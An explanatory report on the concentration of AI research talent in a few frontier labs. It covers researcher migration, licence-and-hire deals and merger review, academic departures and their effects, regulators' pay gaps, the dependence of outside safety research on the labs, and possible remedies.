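The think tank MacroPolo traced the careers of researchers whose papers the NeurIPS conference accepted in 2022, treating them as roughly the top fifth of the field. About 47 percent had taken their first degrees in China, but only 28 percent worked there, up from 11 percent in 2019, while 42 percent worked in the United States. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites MacroPolo's estimate that 42 percent of top-tier researchers move abroad, and argues that this weakens AI research in poorer countries, which can't match the pay or resources of large foreign companies.

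More recent data also show China gaining. American institutions contributed to 64 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021 and 46 of the top 100 of 2024, while the number for Chinese institutions rose from 33 to 41. (Papers with authors in both countries count for both.) In 2025 the United States produced 50 notable models and China 30. Chinese labs also rely less than they once did on researchers trained abroad. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China.

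Publication counts probably understate America's lead at the frontier, because DeepSeek and Alibaba publish more about their best models than OpenAI and Anthropic do. Stanford HAI uses data from Zeki, which counts 220,520 authors and inventors of AI work in the United States, about two-fifths of the total across 21 countries, not including China. Zeki identifies people from papers, datasets and models, so its count also misses engineers whose work stays secret.

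The same data show far fewer researchers moving to the United States. America's net gain, averaged over 12 months, fell from about 325 people at its peak in 2022 to 26 in 2025. This will reduce America's share slowly, because so many researchers already live there.

### How compute, talent and capital reinforce one another

Researchers want to work where they can run large experiments. Investors want to back companies with well-known researchers, and those companies spend much of the money on compute, which attracts more researchers. Okolo and Raji describe a similar cycle, in which leading companies attract talent, secure more funding and strengthen their lead.

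Evidence supports each step. Houssard's review of earlier research finds that companies' compute and private data help them draw people away from universities. Thinking Machines Lab raised about $2 billion in 2025, before releasing a product, largely because investors trusted its founders. Li and colleagues report that Alphabet, Google's parent company, projected capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026, nearly double its 2025 total, as it expanded its AI infrastructure.

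Such a loop widens a lead only if a lead in one round produces a larger lead in the next. Suppose a lab has 10 percent more compute than its rival. If this attracts enough researchers and capital to buy 8 percent more compute than the rival in the next round, the lead shrinks to 8 percent and, at the same rate, to 6.4 percent in the round after that. If it attracts enough to buy 12 percent more, the lead grows to 12 percent and then to 14.4 percent. The small hiring advantage that Li's team found suggests that the loop was weak before 2022. The cost of a frontier model has risen steeply since then, which has probably made the loop stronger.

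Money and compute don't guarantee that a company will build good models or keep its researchers. Meta had plenty of both when its Llama 4 models disappointed, and researchers who dislike their company can persuade investors to fund a new one. But a start-up has to keep raising money for larger training runs, and several well-known founders have found it easier to take their teams to a company that already had the compute.

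The loop explains concentration in a few companies better than concentration in the Bay Area, because a lab can rent compute in another state. People stay in the Bay Area partly because they can change employers without moving, and California's courts won't enforce most non-competes. Investors are also nearby.

### How a licence-and-hire deal works

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company pays to license a start-up's technology and hires its leading staff, without buying the start-up. Lawyers often call this a reverse acqui-hire. The law firm Mintz's briefing *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) notes that such deals can also include access to data or other commercial agreements.

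Microsoft's deal with Inflection in March 2024 set the pattern for later deals. Inflection made a chatbot called Pi and had raised about $1.5 billion, but it was competing with much larger companies. Microsoft paid it $620 million to license its models and another $30 million for a promise not to sue over Microsoft's hiring of its staff, according to American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors.

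Mustafa Suleyman, one of Inflection's founders, became head of Microsoft's consumer AI business, and almost all of the team moved with him. Inflection got a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses. Microsoft got the people and the right to use the models without having to take on the debts, contracts or legal disputes that might have come with buying the company.

This structure can also change who gets the money. Suppose a buyer will spend $1 billion on a start-up owned 60 percent by investors, 25 percent by the founders and 15 percent by other staff. In a simple purchase, the investors would get $600 million, the founders $250 million and the other staff $150 million. The buyer could instead pay the start-up $500 million for a licence and spend the other $500 million on pay for the founders and 30 engineers.

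If the start-up passes the whole licence fee to its shareholders, each group gets half as much for its shares. The founders and the 30 engineers share another $500 million, which investors and the remaining staff don't get. The founders have a conflict of interest, since they help negotiate both the licence fee and their own pay. Investors can often protect themselves because the founders may need their consent, but junior staff usually can't.

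Google's 2025 deal with the coding start-up Windsurf came close to this example. Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion, with about half reportedly going to Windsurf's investors and half to the roughly 40 people it hired. More than 200 others stayed behind, and many recent recruits initially expected to receive nothing. Three days later another start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy what was left of Windsurf and promised every remaining employee a share of the proceeds.

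| Start-up and buyer | Payment | Who moved | Investors | The company left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, Microsoft (2024) | $650 million | Almost the whole team | Received money from the payment | Sold AI to businesses |
| Character.AI, Google (2024) | Reportedly $2.7 billion | Two founders and about 30 researchers | Reportedly got 2.5 times the value of their shares in 2023 | Kept its chatbot app but stopped building its own large models |
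| Windsurf, Google (2025) | $2.4 billion | Chief executive, another founder and about 40 people in all | Reportedly got about half the payment | Cognition bought it |
| Scale AI, Meta (2025) | $14.3 billion for a 49 percent stake | Chief executive and some colleagues | Received cash and kept shares | Lost customers and cut 14 percent of its staff |

Scale AI's deal differs from the others because Meta bought shares instead of a licence. The deal also left most of Scale's staff in place, but Scale sold data to Meta's rivals, and Google and OpenAI withdrew work once Meta owned nearly half the company. Character.AI and Windsurf had products that the remaining staff could keep running without the founders. The staff left behind therefore did best when the start-up still had a business that didn't depend on those who left.

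The buyer may not benefit for long. Shazeer announced he was leaving Google less than two years after the Character.AI deal brought him back.

### Why these deals can escape merger review

American companies must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before completing a merger above a certain size. The threshold is $133.9 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). The companies then usually have to wait 30 days while officials decide whether to investigate.

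The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which sets these rules, covers purchases of voting shares, assets or control of a business. A company that grants a non-exclusive licence can still license the same technology to others, so the parties can argue that they have not transferred an asset. Nobody owns employees, and any company may offer them jobs, so the licence and the hiring each look like ordinary business. Meta's stake in Scale AI was in non-voting shares, which the notification rules don't cover.

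Officials can still challenge a deal that companies didn't have to report, as Mondaq's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* explains. But they may hear about it only after the staff have moved, and a court can't order researchers to return to their old employer the way it can order a company to sell a factory.

The penalty for wrongly failing to notify, about $53,000 a day or $19 million a year, is also small compared with the largest deals. In December 2025, Nvidia agreed to pay $17 billion to license technology from the chip start-up Groq and hire its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other executives. A year of fines would add about 0.1 percent to that price.

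The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal to avoid review, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Nvidia's spokesperson defended the deal as good for innovation and consumers. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, points out that this doesn't address how the deal was structured. To win, officials would have to argue that it worked as a merger even though Groq still exists and can license its technology to others. Stanciuc reports that they could seek fines but are unlikely to undo the deal.

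The FTC has become more critical of these deals too. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in January 2026 that it was starting to examine whether companies were using them to get around merger review (Bloomberg, *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, 2026). In March its top antitrust official said the deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, 2026). Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal have also written to both agencies about the deals. By June Ferguson had told MLex (2026) that the FTC had got better at spotting the deals before they closed and was studying whether its existing powers were enough.

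Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an inquiry into Microsoft's deal with Inflection in July 2024 and cleared the deal that September. In *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, the CMA treats the deal as a merger it could review, but finds no realistic prospect that it would substantially reduce competition. Computer Weekly quotes the CMA's view that hiring a team with relevant know-how, "even without further assets", may be enough to bring a deal under merger law.

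The European Commission also considered the Inflection deal a merger, but dropped the case after national governments withdrew their requests for a review. None of these inquiries has blocked or undone a licence-and-hire deal.

Clearing the Inflection deal may have been right, since losing a struggling start-up does little harm to competition. But an authority that reviews each deal separately could miss their combined effect. Suppose ten start-ups each have an independent 10 percent chance of becoming a serious rival to the frontier labs. Any one of them will probably fail, so an official could reasonably approve a deal that removes it. But the chance that at least one of the ten will succeed is 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and approving all ten deals would eliminate that chance.

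## Whether the concentration of talent does harm

A few companies employ most of the people who can build a frontier model, so universities and governments have few of them. Critics say this weakens teaching, regulation and independent safety research, and leaves a small group with too much power. Others think AI would be harder to control if the same people worked at fifty companies instead of five.

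### Lost teachers and open research

Professors left for the labs faster than usual in 2026. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta in July, and Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on leave in March, according to 张's summary of reporting by The Information, *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. The Atlantic counted at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026).

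The labs are also hiring outside computer science. Google and Anthropic recruited three economists from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia who study AI's effect on jobs (Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*). Sarah Soule, the dean of Stanford's business school, has admitted that she worries about losing faculty (The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026)).

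A departure harms students only if nobody else can teach them what the professor knew. The best evidence that this happens comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024), which identified 211 AI professors who fully or partly left North American universities between 2004 and 2018. When a university lost one standard deviation more tenured professors, nearly 5 percent fewer of its later graduates founded AI companies (about 19 founders instead of 20), and those companies raised about 20 percent less early funding.

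Only professors' departures four to six years before students graduated had a clear effect. Most of those students arrived after the professor left, while students who overlapped with the professor had time to learn from them. Founders of other information technology companies were unaffected, so a general decline at these universities probably doesn't explain the result. Gofman and Jin also found no sign that the best doctoral students went elsewhere. If the same delay applies now, the departures of 2026 will affect people who graduate between 2030 and 2032.

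The loss to the economy is smaller than the loss to the students, because 62 of the 211 professors left to found companies. Students can also learn more from online courses and AI models than they could in 2018, though they don't have access to a lab's unpublished research.

Researchers who move to companies publish much less. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American employment records up to 2021, and compared academics who moved to industry with academics who moved to another university. Three years after the move, those in industry were writing 64 percent fewer papers and obtaining 530 percent more patents than the comparison would predict. About 70 percent of those who left academia were still in industry five years later.

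*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, 2021) found that researchers' citations rose at first after they moved to industry, but that the gain shrank the longer they stayed. A later study from the same group, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), found that their papers also became less novel. Neither result proves that the researchers were doing worse work, because their published work would also look less original if companies kept their best ideas secret. The evidence that the public loses access to good research is stronger than the evidence that the research stops.

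Some of that research could not have happened at a university. Google's researchers invented the transformer and published it. 爱范儿 reports that Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined DeepMind because safety research on frontier models needs data, compute and a budget that a university could not provide. If she had stayed at Berkeley, she might have done different research rather than the same research in public.

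Open software may suffer more than papers do. Berkeley's computing labs produced Spark and Ray, widely used tools for spreading work across many machines, in projects that ran for five years (Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*). A professor who leaves halfway through may leave the project without direction. Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, fears that such departures will make Western countries less able to compete with China's open models. Some Western open models come from universities, including the well-regarded Marin 32B, which one of Koyejo's doctoral students at Stanford developed.

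The best reply to these concerns is that universities are replacing the people they lose. Only 3.4 percent of academic AI researchers moved to industry in 2021, according to Akcigit and colleagues, and American and Canadian universities have since hired many more new AI PhDs. Doctoral applicants are also plentiful. When Naomi Saphra was about to start as an assistant professor at Boston University, she received an "avalanche" of emails from prospective students months before the deadline (Zucker, in *AI Talent Frenzy Complicates How Universities Retain, Recruit Doctoral Students*).

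But industry disproportionately draws highly cited researchers early in their careers. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites an estimate that those about five years in were 100 times as likely to move to industry within a year as ten-year veterans with average citations. New PhDs can't immediately replace the researchers who leave. Doctoral students are also tempted to leave, since those in computer science at Harvard receive $4,205 a month. Jim Collins of MIT told a reporter that companies were "eating seed corn for the field" (Parekh, in *AI*).

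The labs are not the only reason researchers leave academia. Semafor's *Now hiring neuroscientists for AI* cites an estimate that the American government had cut $323 million in neuroscience grants by June 2025. A researcher who has just lost a grant might have left even without an offer from OpenAI.

### Governments that can't match the pay

A regulator that doesn't understand a frontier model has to take the company's word for how safe it is. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and the economist Bharat Chandar (2026) argue that society risks losing the expertise to govern what the labs build. For the median researcher at OpenAI, they write, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. An official who has only used public models may not realise how fast research inside the lab is going.

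Three public bodies do most of the work of understanding these models in Britain, the United States and the European Union. None can pay what a lab pays:

| Employer | Size | Pay for technical specialists |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £65,000 to £145,000 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024 | Federal salaries generally stop just below $200,000 |
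| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff of all kinds in 2025 | Basic pay from roughly €4,000 a month for contract staff |
| Anthropic | About 5,300 staff of all kinds | $320,000 to $560,000 in one engineering advert |

The British figures come from a 2025 job advert, *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*, and the Anthropic range comes from a weaker source, the recruiter Zero G Talent's blog post *Anthropic's John Jumper Hire and Claude Code Blitz*. The comparison probably understates the pay gap, because a typical frontier researcher earns about $1 million a year including equity. OpenAI's British staff cost the company an average of £2.3 million each in 2025, about sixteen times the highest salary at the nearby institute.

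The UK AI Security Institute has hired well despite low pay. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. The institute has grown from about 30 technical staff to more than 100. Some people evidently accept a large pay cut for public service, just as some accept a smaller one to work at a lab whose mission they like.

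Regulators also don't need to be able to build what they regulate. Bank supervisors earn less than the bankers they examine, but they can demand records and punish banks that lie. A government could likewise require a lab to hand over its test results and let officials repeat a sample of the tests. That would take a few dozen good people rather than a few thousand. But bank supervisors had these powers and still failed to prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

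The British institute's lack of legal power is a greater weakness than its size. Its priority access to top models depends on agreements with the companies. A lab that disliked its findings could grant less access in the next agreement, and officials could not test a model without access to it, however expert they were.

### Safety researchers who depend on the labs

Outside safety researchers often need a lab's models, compute or money, and many hope to work at one. People tend to avoid offending an organisation they need, so critics worry that even independent researchers will hold back criticism of the labs.

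Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety. There is no reliable recent figure for how many of them work outside the frontier labs, partly because people disagree about what counts as safety work. An engineer who trains Claude to refuse requests for weapons recipes does safety work by some definitions and product work by others. Still, the UK institute alone has several times as many technical staff as Daniel Kokotajlo estimated OpenAI had working on long-term dangers in 2024, so a good deal of expertise evidently exists outside the companies.

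In the forum post *Akash's Shortform*, Akash argues that the labs can influence people they don't employ. According to Akash, many newcomers to AI safety want a lab job one day and keep quiet without being asked, because they believe that a reputation for criticising the labs would ruin their chances.

This is one person's impression, and there are counterexamples. Jan Leike, for example, was publicly criticising OpenAI when Anthropic hired him. As long as several labs compete, a critic of one can work for another. But competition doesn't help a researcher who thinks all the labs should stop, so self-censorship is probably strongest for the most fundamental criticism.

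Researchers inside a lab have better access to its models but less freedom to publish. Suppose a model has 100 serious flaws. The lab's own team finds 80, and the company publishes half of them, or 40. Outside researchers with limited access find 40 and publish them all. If the two sets of discoveries are independent, the public learns of 64 flaws, because the outsiders also find 40 percent of the 60 that the company did not publish.

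If every outsider joined the lab, its team might find 90 flaws and the company would publish 45. More flaws might get fixed, but the public would know about fewer of them. If the outsiders instead stayed outside and got the same access as employees, they would find 80, and the public would learn of 88.

Better access for outsiders is therefore more valuable than a simple choice between working inside or outside the companies would suggest. Amodei's promise in September to treat outside evaluators like employees could matter a great deal, provided the evaluators can publish what they find. The UK institute has also signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind. Such partnerships give researchers access that they could then lose, and readers of the joint papers can't easily tell whether the researchers left anything out.

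The same problem is spreading to other fields. The economists Google and Anthropic hired will help produce research for decision-makers in government and business. They may write what they would have written as professors, but if the companies employ most of the people with good data on how AI affects jobs, a legislator who doubts their conclusions will have few people outside the companies to ask.

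### A few hundred people deciding for everyone

One objection, which would hold even if the labs' staff were wise and honest, is that people should have some say in decisions that could gravely affect them. A few hundred unelected executives and senior researchers now make many such decisions about AI, including which abilities to develop and how much danger to accept.

The objection is strongest for people outside the United States, because they can't vote for a Congress that could regulate the labs. Okolo and Raji argue that companies such as Google and OpenAI set standards in practice that other countries have to follow, and that most of those countries also have little part in writing the formal rules. About 13 African countries had drafted or adopted AI strategies by July 2025. The African Union also has one, but it doesn't bind African governments or American AI companies.

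Leaving control of AI companies to legislatures is reasonable when a mistake is visible and officials can correct it, as when a chatbot gives bad medical advice and the company has to change it. A defender of the labs can say that private companies often make decisions that affect everyone, and that the public controls carmakers through laws rather than by voting on each new design. If legislatures have not passed similar laws for AI, the defender can add, the fault is theirs. This defense is weak when a decision is secret or irreversible, because lawmakers can't object to a training run they don't know about, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public.

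Staff pressure can make this better or worse. It gives thousands of people a say in a decision that a chief executive might otherwise make alone, but they are an unusual group. Akcigit and colleagues found that around 2020, AI researchers in American industry had a median age of 37 and only 23 percent were women. They come from many countries, and fewer than half were born in the United States. But they don't represent their home countries, and people there can't vote them out.

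Pressure from staff can ease the problem of legitimacy or worsen it, depending on what they ask for. When OpenAI's researchers pressed the company to support independent audits, they were trying to give outsiders more control, which eases the problem. When nearly all the company's employees demanded Sam Altman's return in 2023, they helped defeat the board that was meant to restrain it. That kind of pressure worsens the problem, whether or not Altman was the better leader.

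Refusals of military work are a harder case, because an elected government wanted the technology. An employee who won't help build a targeting system is exercising a right that nearly everyone has, and the government can still get the system if the Pentagon can go to another supplier, as it has before. But the more concentrated the talent, the harder it is to separate an act of conscience from an exercise of political power. If only one lab could do the work, its staff could veto the decisions of elected officials. Some people would welcome that veto in the case of mass surveillance, but the same staff could also block something the public needed.

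### What concentration makes easier

Building a frontier model takes hundreds of people who can work closely together. If the same experts worked in groups of ten, each group would repeat the others' failed experiments and none could afford the final training run. Some research that benefits everyone, such as AlphaFold, has also come from large company teams.

Sanders and Schneier cite evidence that papers from larger collaborations had more impact throughout 1900 to 2011. They use this evidence to argue against spending fortunes on individual stars, but it also supports gathering people into big teams. It doesn't show that those teams have to belong to a few companies. For example, more than a thousand scientists at many institutions worked together to detect gravitational waves and published their methods.

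A company can also break up a successful team when its priorities change. Google has reassigned most of the AlphaFold paper's original authors over the past year, and nearly a quarter of the full-time core authors have left, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 爱范儿. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google's science research, replied that the team had widened its work rather than changed direction.

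The argument from oversight is more persuasive. Suppose a government has 100 people who can examine frontier models. It can assign 20 to each of five labs, but only two to each of 50. Labs also find it harder to agree as their number grows, because five labs form 10 pairs that have to trust each other and 50 form 1,225. President Trump's accord in September needed only six signatures. Fewer labs also means fewer places where a thief could steal a dangerous model.

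However, governments may still struggle to control companies that are easy to find. Five rich labs can hire the government's best examiners, fund election campaigns and threaten to move elsewhere. If two of them make the same mistake, there may be no large group of independent experts to notice it. Having few labs to watch would help a government with strong legal powers and its own staff, but a government without these would mostly face stronger opponents.

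This argument also supports having a small number of labs much more than it supports having few experts elsewhere. Five labs could build all the frontier models while universities, regulators and non-profits employed thousands of people able to check those models.

### What the remedies have achieved

**Public compute.** Professors leave universities largely to get more compute, so a government can try to supply it. BCG's *How Universities Lead AI Research* describes a $457 million academic computing facility funded by the US National Science Foundation. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every four days in the third quarter of 2026. Public funding on this scale can support academics who study smaller models, but it can't keep those who want to train frontier models.

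Two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre built Apertus, a language model with open weights, data and development process. Sanders and Schneier praise it for being designed for trustworthy use in industry and public administration instead of to compete with the frontier labs. Outsiders can study how Apertus learned something in a way they can't with Claude, but this doesn't help them find dangers that appear only in the most capable models.

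Britain has had the best results from raising government pay. In the UK institute's advert, a £76,230 allowance for technical skill raised the highest salary from £68,770 to £145,000. Few senior researchers would have come from OpenAI for the lower amount, but the institute's growth doesn't prove that the allowance worked, since its mission and its access to models also attract people.

Britain could afford to go further. Paying 100 specialists another £200,000 each would cost £20 million a year, which is tiny compared with the sums at stake. The obstacle is political, because each would then earn about twice as much as the prime minister.

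Universities would struggle to match industry pay. In 2021, the top 1 percent of AI researchers in industry earned about $1.5 million more than the top 1 percent in academia. One raise of that size would cover the stipends of about 30 Harvard doctoral students. Sanders and Schneier would rather raise pay for students and postdoctoral researchers and limit it for famous professors. That might preserve the supply of future teachers, but it could speed up the loss of tenured professors, whose departures did the most damage in Gofman and Jin's study.

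**Joint appointments and leave.** A professor who works part-time for a lab can bring knowledge back to students. Such work is already common enough to appear in tax and employment data, which show that a growing share of academic AI researchers' income comes from second jobs. But it also reduces independence. Studies that Houssard reviews find that research involving companies concentrates on a narrower set of tasks and methods.

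Full-time leave works less well. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who are on leave at AI labs to stay there, because it is hard to give up a company's resources and return to graduate students with very limited equipment. About 70 percent of those who leave remain in industry, which supports his view. Universities that hold a post open could ask for something in return, such as a promise to teach one course a year.

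A lab can lend an engineer to a government on a one-year secondment, which gives officials current knowledge without the government having to match the engineer's pay. The UK institute accepts secondees, but there is little public evidence about what they have contributed. Someone who holds unvested equity in a lab should not assess that lab's models, or a rival's. Secondees would be most useful in an emergency, when a government needs expertise within days. LawAI has published a report on how the United States could bring in technical experts during an AI-related security crisis. Officials would have to settle security clearances and conflicts of interest before an emergency.

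**Outside grants.** Long grants can give researchers some of the freedom that labs offer. The Arc Institute, which donors founded with $650 million, gives scientists renewable eight-year appointments with full salaries and lab support. According to BCG, it has produced a new tool for editing DNA and, with Nvidia, an AI model of DNA. The National Science Foundation has started a $1 billion programme to support similar independent organisations. Arc's success is in biology, where a well-funded group can still do leading work without a frontier lab's compute.

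Grants may achieve more if they pay for checking AI models rather than building them. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities can't compete at the frontier and should act as independent judges of research and a counterweight to private interests. Universities are already hiring for part of that role. Palmer (2026), in *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree*, reports that demand for philosophers of AI is booming while other humanities scholars struggle to find work. Philosophers can examine a lab's arguments, but engineers are needed to test its models, and a grant that pays for them will do little unless the lab gives them access. Funders could make that access a condition of their grants, and governments could require it by law.
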